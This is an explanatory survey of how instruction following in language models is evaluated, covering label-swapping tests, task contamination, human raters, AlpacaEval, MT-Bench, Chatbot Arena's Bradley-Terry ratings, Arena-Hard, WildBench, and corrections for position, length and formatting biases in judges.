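T0 got 34% of the classification items in Super-NaturalInstructions right, below the same guessing baseline, because only 65% of its replies were permitted labels. When Kung and Peng restricted it to those labels, its accuracy rose to 51.3%, above the 47.1% of a small Tk-Instruct model under the same restriction. The original ranking therefore partly measured how well each model formatted its answers.

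Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, relied more on definitions than Tk-Instruct did. Kung and Peng tested it without training it on Super-NaturalInstructions. Simplifying the definitions lowered its score by 3.4 points on classification tasks and by 9.6 on the others, which have no short list of labels to choose from. Their results for Tk-Instruct therefore may not apply to every instruction-tuned model, and they tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

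### Asking for the opposite label

Spoiling an instruction while keeping the old answer key shows whether the model needed the instruction. To test whether it can follow one, an evaluator can change the instruction so that the right answer changes too. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, do this by changing the verbalizer, the rule that says which word stands for which label. A model judging film reviews might have to write:

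- "positive" for a positive review (a natural label)
- "foo" for a positive review (a neutral label)
- "negative" for a positive review (an unnatural label)

The review and the required judgement stay the same when the label changes. A model that judges sentiment perfectly but ignores the rule scores 100% with the natural label and 0% with the unnatural one.

Li and colleagues applied twelve such rules to nine two-label datasets, using 100 examples per rule and dataset and no solved examples in the prompt. They tested models from four families, Flan-T5, OPT-IML, Vicuna and OpenAI's GPT series. The strongest OpenAI models did almost as well with neutral labels as with natural ones. With unnatural labels, average accuracy was lower than with natural labels by 11.8 points for ChatGPT and 15.7 points for GPT-4. On the hardest rule, which swaps a dataset's own label names, both scored about as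 well as random guessing.

The average hides a large difference between tasks. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, swapping the labels raised ChatGPT's accuracy by 1% and lowered GPT-4's by 5%. On SICK, an inference dataset, their accuracy fell by 96% and 99%. Guessing on a two-label task would give about 50%, so a score near zero most likely means that the model kept giving the usual label. Each model therefore followed the label-swapping rule almost perfectly on one task and hardly ever on the other.

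Li and colleagues suggest that swapped labels are harder for inference because the task itself takes more reasoning. In support of this, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt greatly improved both models on inference, though it made ChatGPT worse on all three sentiment datasets. Even with this prompt, GPT-4 remained 24.3 points below its accuracy with natural labels. But reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because the two paraphrase datasets pose the same kind of question and ChatGPT handled swapped labels on only one of them.

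With unnatural labels, accuracy rose with model size for Vicuna and the GPT series, fell for OPT-IML, and fell and then rose for Flan-T5. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) has since adapted the method to models that process images as well as text.

### What model size changed

In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) ran a newer test of the same kind on five sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba. They told the models to pick a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. Each task had three datasets and three wordings of the instruction.

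A weak model may avoid the usual answer simply because it doesn't know it. To separate that from following the instruction, they count only the questions that a model answered correctly when asked normally:

failure rate = P(usual answer when told to deviate | correct answer when asked normally)

The table gives normal accuracy, then the failure rate, for one dataset from each task. All figures are percentages, averaged over the three wordings.

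| Parameters | Multiple choice (RACE-Middle) | Sentiment (Rotten Tomatoes) | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70 / 96 | 82 / 94 | 9 / 61 |
| 2 billion | 81 / 98 | 85 / 84 | 6 / 22 |
| 4 billion | 91 / 81 | 89 / 37 | 48 / 20 |
| 9 billion | 93 / 25 | 90 / 50 | 78 / 5 |
| 27 billion | 95 / 4 | 92 / 9 | 97 / 18 |

Sentiment classification shows most clearly that a model can do well on a task without following the instruction. The smallest model looked similar to the largest on the normal task, where it was only ten points less accurate, but it ignored the request for the opposite label in 94% of the relevant cases, compared with 9% for the largest.

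The trend has exceptions. On Rotten Tomatoes, the 9-billion model failed more often than the 4-billion one, and its failure rate varied greatly with the wording. In arithmetic, the largest model solved the most problems but gave the undoubled answer more often than the 9-billion model. The arithmetic figures are the least reliable. The smallest model solved only about 16 of the 180 problems, so its failure rate depends on very few cases. The measure also counts any number except the original answer as a success, including a wrongly calculated double.

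These failure rates apply to models that answer without reasoning first. Farajidizaji and Raina turned off Qwen's thinking mode, and for multiple choice and sentiment they read the answer from the probabilities of the first word. The same models might do better if they could reason first, given the effect of step-by-step prompting on inference in GPT-4. The study also tested only one model family, so it can't show whether size itself made the difference or whether the difference depends on how Alibaba trains its models.

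### When is a task really unseen?

The tasks discussed so far were new to the model's instruction tuning, but its pretraining data may have included them. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) distinguish test data contamination, where the training data contain the test questions and their answers, from task contamination, where they contain other solved examples of the same task. If a model's training data contain 33 solved inference problems, inference is not an unseen task for that model, even if it has never seen the pair about weapons in Iraq.

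For ordinary benchmarks, training on related tasks is often acceptable. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) treats related tasks in the training data as an expected part of general instruction tuning and audits its 6.07 million examples for overlap with the test questions. A held-out-task test requires that the training data contain no related tasks, which a search for copied questions cannot establish.

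Li and Flanigan looked for task contamination in 12 models, using 16 classification datasets. They compared datasets released before a model's developers collected its training data with datasets released afterwards. On the older datasets, models were far more likely to beat a baseline that always gives the most common label. They also asked models to produce training examples for each task. In 51 combinations of model and dataset, the dataset was newer than the training data and the model produced no such examples. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of the 51.

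Li and Flanigan found no relation between a dataset's release date and the accuracy of models trained directly on it, which suggests that newer datasets are not simply harder. A more serious reservation is that the open models in the study also scored close to the baseline on older datasets, so some of the 50 failures may reflect weak models more than clean data. The evidence is stronger for OpenAI's models. Between two successive versions of GPT-3, performance rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on later ones, which a general improvement in following instructions would not explain.

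A release date after a model's training cutoff doesn't guarantee that a task was unseen either, because running a test on a commercial model can give its provider a copy of the test. The FOMC dataset came out after the training cutoff of the GPT-3 models, but its creators had already tried it on GPT-3, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI then used those queries in training.

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *SELF-INSTRUCT*, left newer versions of InstructGPT out of their Super-NaturalInstructions test because OpenAI had trained those versions on recent user data, which the researchers thought was likely to include the test set. On that test, they compared their own model with only the oldest version of InstructGPT, text-davinci-001. They included all three versions in a separate test on instructions they had just written.

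Outsiders can rarely check whether a model saw a test task in training. In *Position*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined 30 language models and found that developers reported the overlap between training and test data for only nine. Four of these had open training data that anyone could search, and five had published overlap statistics. For the other 21, readers can only assume that a test task was unseen.

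When the training data can be checked, tasks labelled unseen often turn out not to be. *Joint or Per-Option?* (2026), a paper on small classification models, counts a dataset as unseen only if no training source is the same dataset or corpus and less than 0.5% of its test items overlap with a training text. Under this rule, 4 of the 22 datasets in one benchmark were unseen, as were 145 of the 209 tasks in another. The rule is looser than FLAN's, because it allows training on other datasets for the same task. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) notes that the Tulu 3 mixture, a public collection for instruction tuning, contains some tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, so Super-NaturalInstructions as a whole is not unseen for a model trained on that mixture.

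Training on a type of task can affect a model's score as much as leaked answers can. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. At equal pretraining compute, models from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. After they trained every model on the same task-relevant data, no significant difference remained. On two other benchmarks, the newer models did better only when the questions were in MMLU's multiple-choice format, which suggests that their advantage came more from familiarity with the format than from memorised answers.

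Their remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test. This makes comparisons of task competence fairer, but it doesn't work for tests on unseen tasks, because the task is no longer unseen after the practice.

### What a controlled split still measures

The better remedy is to control the training. Researchers can tune copies of one pretrained model on different data and test them all on the same held-out tasks. Because the copies share the same pretraining, differences between their scores come from the tuning. If the pretraining data are public, researchers can also search them for the test tasks. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) used OLMo-2, whose training data are public, because the study required historical texts that the model had never seen.

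Wang, Kordi and colleagues compared copies of GPT-3 tuned on different data. Before tuning, GPT-3 scored 6.8 on the 119 English test tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions. Tuning raised the score to 37.9 with T0's data, 39.9 with instructions that GPT-3 had generated itself, and 49.5 with the Super-NaturalInstructions training tasks. GPT-3's pretraining data are secret, but the tuned copies share the same pretraining, so it cannot explain the gaps between them. Format can explain part of the gaps, and Wang, Kordi and colleagues attribute the advantage of the Super-NaturalInstructions training tasks to their similarity to the test tasks in style and formatting.

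A controlled split between training and test tasks measures how far training on some tasks helps with others. That is useful to a developer choosing training data, even if part of the help comes from the answer format. A score on user-style requests doesn't isolate this transfer, because the training may have included similar requests. Checking familiar constraints doesn't isolate it either, although later work holds some constraint types out of training.

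Success on an unseen task does not show how much of the ability tuning created and how much it only brought out. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) tuned LLaMA-2 and Mistral models on 37 tasks grouped into FLAN's clusters, then tested them on tasks inside and outside the training set. The tuned models tended to do well on the same tasks that their untuned counterparts could do when given a few solved examples. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining limits what a tuned model can do. The correlation is consistent with that conclusion, but differences in task difficulty alone would also produce it.

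## How are user-style requests collected and judged?

A controlled split shows how much training on some research tasks helps with others, but people rarely bring research tasks to a chat assistant. To test how much this matters, Ouyang and colleagues tuned copies of GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections and compared them with InstructGPT on prompts from OpenAI's customers. Human raters preferred InstructGPT's response to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79%.

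They offer two explanations. First, as noted earlier, academic tasks are mostly easy for a program to score, but about 57% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Second, academic datasets tend to have less varied inputs than real users supply. The comparison did favour InstructGPT, because its training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts. Even so, tuning on a wide range of academic tasks had clearly not prepared GPT-3 for what customers asked.

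### Customers' prompts and paid raters

OpenAI collected the prompts from its Playground, a web page where customers could type a prompt and read the response. It left out prompts that reached its models through customers' own products. To limit repetition, Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts with a long shared opening and kept at most 200 from each customer. They also never split one customer's prompts between training and testing, since a customer might send several versions of the same request.

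Customers wrote different prompts for different models. They seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so OpenAI's contractors had to write the first training prompts. Most later prompts came from customers using an early InstructGPT. These prompts could put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test on prompts customers had written for GPT-3, and the results changed little.

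OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters through Upwork and Scale AI. It picked people who did well on a screening test of sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful text. The contractors had to work out what each prompt's writer wanted, and skip the prompt if the task was very unclear. In the final evaluation, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, although it had put helpfulness first during training.

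The contractors rated the overall quality of each response from 1 to 7, but the main measure was a win rate, which is how often they preferred a model's response to one from a fixed baseline. The baseline was a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 tuned only on responses that people had written. Ouyang and colleagues chose it because it performed near the middle of the range. Almost every model would beat a very weak baseline, which would make it hard to tell from the win rates which model was best.

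Raters preferred even the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good responses. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often, so the result didn't just reflect the tastes of the people who trained the model. The original raters agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

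### Requests written for a test

Wang, Kordi and colleagues had no customers to supply requests, so they wrote their own to test Self-Instruct, a method in which GPT-3 generates its own training instructions. They listed areas where people might use a language model, such as email, social media, entertainment and programming, and wrote instructions for each. They deliberately varied the length and format, so some tasks involve tables, code or equations. The set has 252 instructions, each with a reference answer and, where needed, an input.

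Two of the people who had written the instructions then rated the models' responses on four levels:

- A: valid and satisfying
- B: acceptable, with minor errors or imperfections
- C: relevant, but with significant errors
- D: irrelevant or completely invalid

One instruction asks the model to complete a saying that begins "two things are infinite". The reference answer, a quip attributed to Einstein, is that the two things are the universe and human stupidity, and that he isn't sure about the universe. A response that gave only "the universe and human stupidity" got a B. Another response began with the same words but then repeated an unrelated quotation about schooling, and got a C.

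The two raters knew what each instruction was for, while OpenAI's contractors could only guess. But the raters were also comparing their own method with others, so they hid the models' names and shuffled the responses to reduce the risk of bias. They agreed on standards beforehand, then each rated all the responses separately. The published results are one rater's scores, and the other's showed the same trends.

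Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.57. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of responses on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned levels at random but used each level as often as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. If both raters used all four levels equally often, they would agree on 25% of responses by chance, and a kappa of 0.57 would mean they actually agreed on about 68%, since 0.25 + 0.57 × 0.75 ≈ 0.68.

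A kappa of 0.57 is commonly considered moderate agreement. It rose to 0.75 when Wang, Kordi and colleagues merged grade A with B and grade C with D. The raters therefore agreed more on whether a response was acceptable than on how good it was, so comparing models by their share of acceptable responses is safer than comparing them by their share of A grades.

### AlpacaEval's prompts and win rate

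AlpacaEval uses a model judge in place of human raters, and a larger set of 805 prompts. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, list their origins:

- 252 from the Self-Instruct test set
- 188 from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote for training chat models
- 156 from the test set for Koala, a dialogue model for academic research
- 129 from Anthropic's evaluation of helpfulness
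- 80 from the test set for Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA

The collection began as the evaluation set of *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that uses language models in place of human annotators, partly to save money. AlpacaFarm's human annotators earned a median of $21 an hour, and having them evaluate one model on all 805 prompts cost $242.

In AlpacaEval, the model under test answers every prompt. A judge, usually GPT-4 in the original version, then reads each prompt with that model's answer and one from Davinci-003, a later version of InstructGPT, and picks the better answer. Wang, Ivison and colleagues randomised the order of the answers because a judge may favour whichever comes first.

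A model that wins on 483 of the 805 prompts has a win rate of 60%. One that is exactly as good as Davinci-003 should score about 50%. The win rate is meaningful only relative to the opponent, and it doesn't show whether the winning answers were good or just less bad than the opponent's.

Wang, Ivison and colleagues had people judge responses both individually and in pairs, using the 332 prompts from Self-Instruct and Vicuna. Eighteen researchers and students first decided whether each response was acceptable, meaning that it answered the request without significant errors or repetition. They then compared pairs of responses and decided whether one was clearly better, slightly better or neither was better. Collecting both judgments takes more work, but it shows whether two closely matched responses, such as two letters to a landlord, are both good or both useless.

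### MT-Bench's ratings

AlpacaEval's prompts are single requests, but users often follow up on an answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) test follow-ups with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions they wrote. It has ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences.

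In one MT-Bench question, the model must write an engaging travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. A short program could check the first letters, but in MT-Bench the judge assesses them along with everything else.

GPT-4 gives each of the two answers a score out of 10, and a model's result is the average of all 160 scores. Because each model is scored on its own, this method scales better than comparing every pair of models, which would take 1,225 pairings for 50 models. However, Zheng and colleagues warn that separate scores may miss small differences between two models' answers. Scores are also likely to shift more than comparisons do if the judge model changes.

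The results from Zheng and colleagues show why they wanted a new kind of test. Instruction tuning affected scores on MT-Bench much more strongly than scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. LLaMA-13B, which has had no instruction tuning, scored 47.0% on MMLU and 2.61 on MT-Bench. Vicuna-13B, the same model tuned on conversations that users had shared, scored 52.1% and 6.39. Tuning the smaller LLaMA-7B on only about 3,000 selected conversations raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95 and its MMLU score by about two points. Zheng and colleagues suggest that so little data mostly taught the model a style that GPT-4 rates highly, so some of the MT-Bench gain may be in style.

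### Visitors' votes in Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, people judge answers to their own requests, whereas the judges described so far didn't need the answers they were judging. A visitor types any prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models side by side, and can continue the conversation before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four voting options: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so that their reputations can't influence it.

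*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site asks for a comparison because it would be hard to get so many different people to use a rating scale consistently. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a later total of over 3 million votes.

The prompts are varied, with the largest of the 600 topics Chiang and colleagues sorted them into accounting for only 1% of prompts. The visitors are probably less varied, because the team expects most to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. Requests typed into a public chat page may also differ from those made in companies' products or in specialised fields.

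A tenant using the site could reject a letter as too harsh for their landlord, which an outside rater who doesn't know the landlord couldn't do. But the tenant might not notice that the letter misstates the law. To see how often visitors make such mistakes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of the same pairs again, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts with a search engine. The students agreed with the visitors 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

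### From votes to ratings

Raw win rates from these votes would be misleading because a model compared mostly with weak opponents would look strong. Chatbot Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that can also rank sports teams. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes each language model as a player and each vote as the result of a match.

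The method gives every model i a rating ξ_i, and the ratings determine the probability that model A beats model B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

If the ratings are equal, the exponent is 0 and the probability is one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the ratings, so adding the same number to every rating doesn't change it. A program searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable.

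The formula can also predict the result for two models that have never been compared directly. The odds that A beats B equal e^(ξ_A − ξ_B), so multiplying the odds that A beats B by the odds that B beats C gives the odds that A beats C. If those odds are 2 to 1 and 3 to 1, A should beat C with odds of 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time.

Leaderboards usually convert the ratings to the Elo scale, familiar from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

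P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In May 2024, Chatbot Arena rated GPT-4o at 1293 and Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct at 1213 on difficult English prompts. That 80-point gap gives GPT-4o an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−80/400)), or about 61%, so it would still lose about four of every ten decided votes. Even against the much weaker Llama-2-7B-chat, rated 1012, its expected win rate was only about 83%.

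These predictions rely on a single number for each model's strength, but that strength varies by topic. In a small test with 30 prompts per topic and a language model as the judge, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70B-chat on 96.7% of prompts about programming games in Python, but on only 53.3% of prompts about film recommendations. A rating gap averages over whatever visitors ask, so someone who mainly wants film recommendations might hardly notice a difference between two models that are far apart on the leaderboard.

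The site favours pairs of models for which another vote would reduce the uncertainty most, and later weights each vote to correct for how often its pair appeared. In a simulation based on past votes, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate the models' win rates against each other as precisely as 6,800 votes on random pairs.

Each rating also has a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in the votes. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so several models can share a rank.

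### Difficult prompts from real conversations

Developers can't wait for thousands of votes each time they change a model. They could have a model judge answers to a fixed sample of visitors' prompts, but many of those prompts are too easy to separate good models from mediocre ones, and some are just "hi". Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, developed an automatic way to pick harder prompts. They used it to select 500 of 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts for a benchmark called Arena-Hard-Auto, or Arena-Hard.

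They first removed duplicates, conversations with several turns, and prompts in languages other than English, then grouped the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it had:

- a specific request
- a need for expert knowledge
- complexity
- problem-solving
- creativity
- technical accuracy
- a real-world use

Li, Chiang and colleagues dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged fewer than five. They then chose 250 of the remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each. Topics such as game development and mathematical proofs scored well, while "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored poorly.

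For each prompt, a judge compares the model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo by default, first writes its own solution, then states its preference on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, once in each order, which gives 1,000 judgements per model. The Bradley-Terry method turns these judgements into scores. The whole evaluation costs about $20 per model.

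The selection makes the test more sensitive but less typical of what people ask. Li, Chiang and colleagues count two models as clearly separated when their confidence intervals don't overlap. Among 20 leading models, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs and MT-Bench 22.6%. But Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) found in *WildBench* that over 57% of Arena-Hard's prompts are about writing or fixing code. The seven qualities probably explain this, since a programming request can easily have six of them, whereas a request for a tactful letter to a landlord hardly needs technical accuracy or expert knowledge. Li, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the qualities may favour technical subjects.

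Lin, Deng and colleagues also criticise AlpacaEval, which contains questions as simple as "What is the capital of Australia?" and more than 20 requests for recipes. For WildBench they wanted difficult requests in roughly the proportions in which people make them. They started with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between real users and chatbots, and narrowed it down in stages:

1. They removed very short and very long requests, conversations of more than five turns, toxic content and anything not in English.
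2. They removed near duplicates and kept only the last conversation from each device, so that no single user could dominate.
3. Three models rated each task's difficulty, and the researchers dropped tasks that all three found easy.
4. They sampled 1,500 of the remaining tasks to match the original mix of categories.
5. Human reviewers removed nonsensical tasks, which left 1,024.

They also arranged for WildChat to withhold these conversations from its public release, so that developers wouldn't train on them by accident.

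One request asks for an essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, the meeting of leaders of major economies. The essay must be "beautiful and poetic", use plenty of factual data and refer to ancient Indian history. A program could check the length, but judging the other requirements means reading the essay. WildBench's judge works through a checklist of such points for each task before giving a verdict, as a later section explains.

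WildBench has two scores. For WB-Score, GPT-4-Turbo grades each response from 1 to 10. For WB-Reward, it compares the response with those of three opposing models of different strengths, and awards 1 point for a much better response, 0.5 for a slightly better one, 0 for a tie and the corresponding negative values for losses. A model's reward depends heavily on the opponent. With the average reward multiplied by 100, GPT-4o scored 1.5 against GPT-4-Turbo and 59.3 against Llama-2-70B-chat.

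### How often model judges agreed with people

Most of these benchmarks depend on model judges agreeing with people. *AlpacaFarm* compared its model judges with the majority view of three human annotators, and AlpacaEval's developers checked theirs against 20,000 human annotations. Zheng and colleagues give the most detailed early figures. They compared GPT-4's verdicts with about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers, which they collected from 58 people, mostly graduate students, and with another 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena.

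| Agreement between | Ties counted | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person (MT-Bench, first turn) | 66% | 85% |
| Two people (MT-Bench, first turn) | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a visitor (Chatbot Arena) | 64% | 87% |
| Random choice | 33% | 50% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, and both columns support this. Their headline figure of over 80% agreement covers only comparisons in which both judges picked a winner. Leaving out ties removed 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people on MT-Bench's first turn, including those in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was reversed.

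Agreement also rose with the gap between two models' win rates, from about 70% when they were similar to nearly 100% when they were far apart. GPT-4 was therefore least dependable for comparing closely matched models, such as two versions of the same model during development.

Some disagreements were probably matters of taste. When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the person GPT-4's explanation. People considered it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

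As with ROUGE-L, rankings of whole models can match people's judgments more closely than single verdicts do. Li, Chiang and colleagues compared Arena-Hard's ranking of 20 models with Chatbot Arena's and found a rank correlation of 93.2%, where 100% would mean the same order. They also report 98.6% for difficult prompts alone, after adjusting both rankings for the length and formatting of answers. For the six best models in their comparison, Lin, Deng and colleagues report a correlation with Chatbot Arena's ratings of 0.98 for WB-Reward and 0.91 for Arena-Hard. Across all 14 models, the correlation was 0.97 for WB-Reward, 0.93 for Arena-Hard and 0.95 for AlpacaEval 2.0, a later version of AlpacaEval.

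Both studies treat Chatbot Arena's ranking as the correct one. A high correlation therefore means a benchmark predicts the votes of the site's visitors, including any that overlook factual errors. It is weaker evidence about the preferences of people who would never visit such a site.

### Which of these tests remain in use in 2026

According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (November 2026), Chatbot Arena's leaderboard is widely cited as a measure of model quality.

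Research on training still uses MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, but sometimes as tests of general capability rather than instruction following. In *LSRIF*, Ren, He and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow constraints with a logical structure, such as "first do this, then that". They measured instruction following with IFEval and five other constraint benchmarks, and reported MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0 under general capabilities, alongside tests of mathematics and science. Their training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 6.6 to 7.0 on MT-Bench and from 26.7 to 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2.0.

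These researchers work at Fudan University and Ant Group, and developers of the largest models may choose differently. MT-Bench in particular leaves little room for higher scores, since GPT-4 already averaged 8.99 out of 10 in 2023.

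## What sways human and model judges, and can it be corrected?

A model judge can agree with people and still pick the worse answer, because some of the same irrelevant features sway both. For example, a judge might prefer one letter to a landlord over another because it is longer, comes first or has neat headings, none of which shows that it did what the tenant asked. Researchers have measured several of these influences and try to reduce them by changing how they present the answers to the judge or by adjusting the scores afterwards.

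### Order of presentation

An evaluator can test whether order sways a judge by showing it the same two answers twice and swapping them the second time. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) did this with 419 pairs. GPT-4 picked the same answer both times on 97% of ordinary pairs and 89% of pairs designed to mislead a judge. Falcon-180B-Chat, an open model, did so on only 12% of pairs when it had to reason first. Two random guesses would match half the time, so Falcon was mostly choosing by position.

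Randomising the order of the answers, as AlpacaEval does, stops a position preference from favouring one model across many comparisons, but single verdicts can still be wrong. Zeng and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge each pair in both orders and, when the two verdicts differed, weigh its two lines of reasoning before deciding. Consistency rose from 92% to 96%, but accuracy slipped from 83.7% to 83.0%, which is possible because a judge can prefer the same wrong answer in either position.

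People have position preferences too. In March 2026, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) began turning 10% of its ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), votes in these comparisons favoured the model on the left and models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier replies. The regression that produces Arena's ratings now includes a term for each bias, but the changelog doesn't give the size of either bias.

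### Length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured the effect of length by comparing a model's answers with its own answers under different length instructions. AlpacaEval's baseline was by then GPT-4 Turbo, which has a win rate of 50% against itself. When the model was told to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate rose to 64.3%. When it was told to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, its win rate fell to 22.9%. Part of the fall may reflect worse answers, since a very short answer can leave out something useful, but the 41-point range for this one model is larger than most gaps between models.

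Weaker models also gained from giving more detail. Claude 2.1 rose from 15.7% to 24.4%, passing the 15.8% that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored with its ordinary answers.

AlpacaEval originally did not correct for length because its creators had found that people had biases similar to the model judge's. Once it became a public leaderboard, however, model developers could exploit the judge's preference for longer answers in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

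### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The correction estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. It uses a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, here whether the judge prefers model m to baseline b on instruction x:

P(m wins) = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

The function logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. The three terms inside it stand for different reasons why a model might win:

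- θ_m − θ_b is the difference in general strength between the model and the baseline.
- φ × tanh(d / s) is the effect of length. Here d is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so once an answer is much longer than its rival, further length hardly matters.
- (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x allows for the difficulty of the instruction, since the baseline may be much better at coding, for example, than at other tasks.

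The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty γ_x of each of the 805 instructions from all the models' results together.
2. For each model separately, find the values of θ, φ and ψ that best predict the judge's verdicts.
3. Set the length term to zero, as if the two answers were equally long.
4. Average the resulting probabilities over all the instructions and multiply by 100.

Suppose that the strength term is −0.4, the length term is −0.5 because the model writes short answers, and the difficulty term is zero. The predicted chance of winning is logistic(−0.9), or 29%. Removing the length term raises it to logistic(−0.4), or 40%. The win rate of Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about two thirds as long as the baseline's, rose by about as much, from 29.0% to 40.4%. The win rate of Snorkel's version of Mistral, an open model with unusually long answers, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%,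 and the model dropped eight places in the ranking.

The correction narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against itself from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The first result is stronger evidence that the correction works, because the increase in correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.07) and Chatbot Arena's voters have a length preference of their own.

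Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes users want a comparison at equal length. Users may not want this when their request sets a length limit. If the tenant asks for at most 120 words, a letter of 131 words should lose because of its length, but the regression has one length effect per model and ignores any length requirements in the instruction. They also found that the correction could raise the win rate of responses that mostly didn't answer the request. An adjustment reduced this effect but didn't remove it.

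### Formatting and tone in human votes

The researchers who ran Chatbot Arena applied a similar correction to its visitors' votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four features to the Bradley-Terry formula: the length of each answer and its numbers of headers, lists and passages in bold. With the ratings ξ from the previous section, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = logistic( ξ_A − ξ_B + γ_1 z_1 + γ_2 z_2 + γ_3 z_3 + γ_4 z_4 )

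Each z is the difference between the two answers' values for one feature, divided by the sum of those values and then rescaled. Each γ is the weight that voters give to that feature. Before rescaling, answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) give 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens give 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens.

The regression estimates the ratings and the four weights together. A model that wins mostly with long, heavily formatted answers gets a lower rating, because the weights explain many of its wins. The leaderboard ranks models by the ratings alone, which is equivalent to setting the style terms to zero.

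Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, probably because answers with lists tend to be longer. The correction moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

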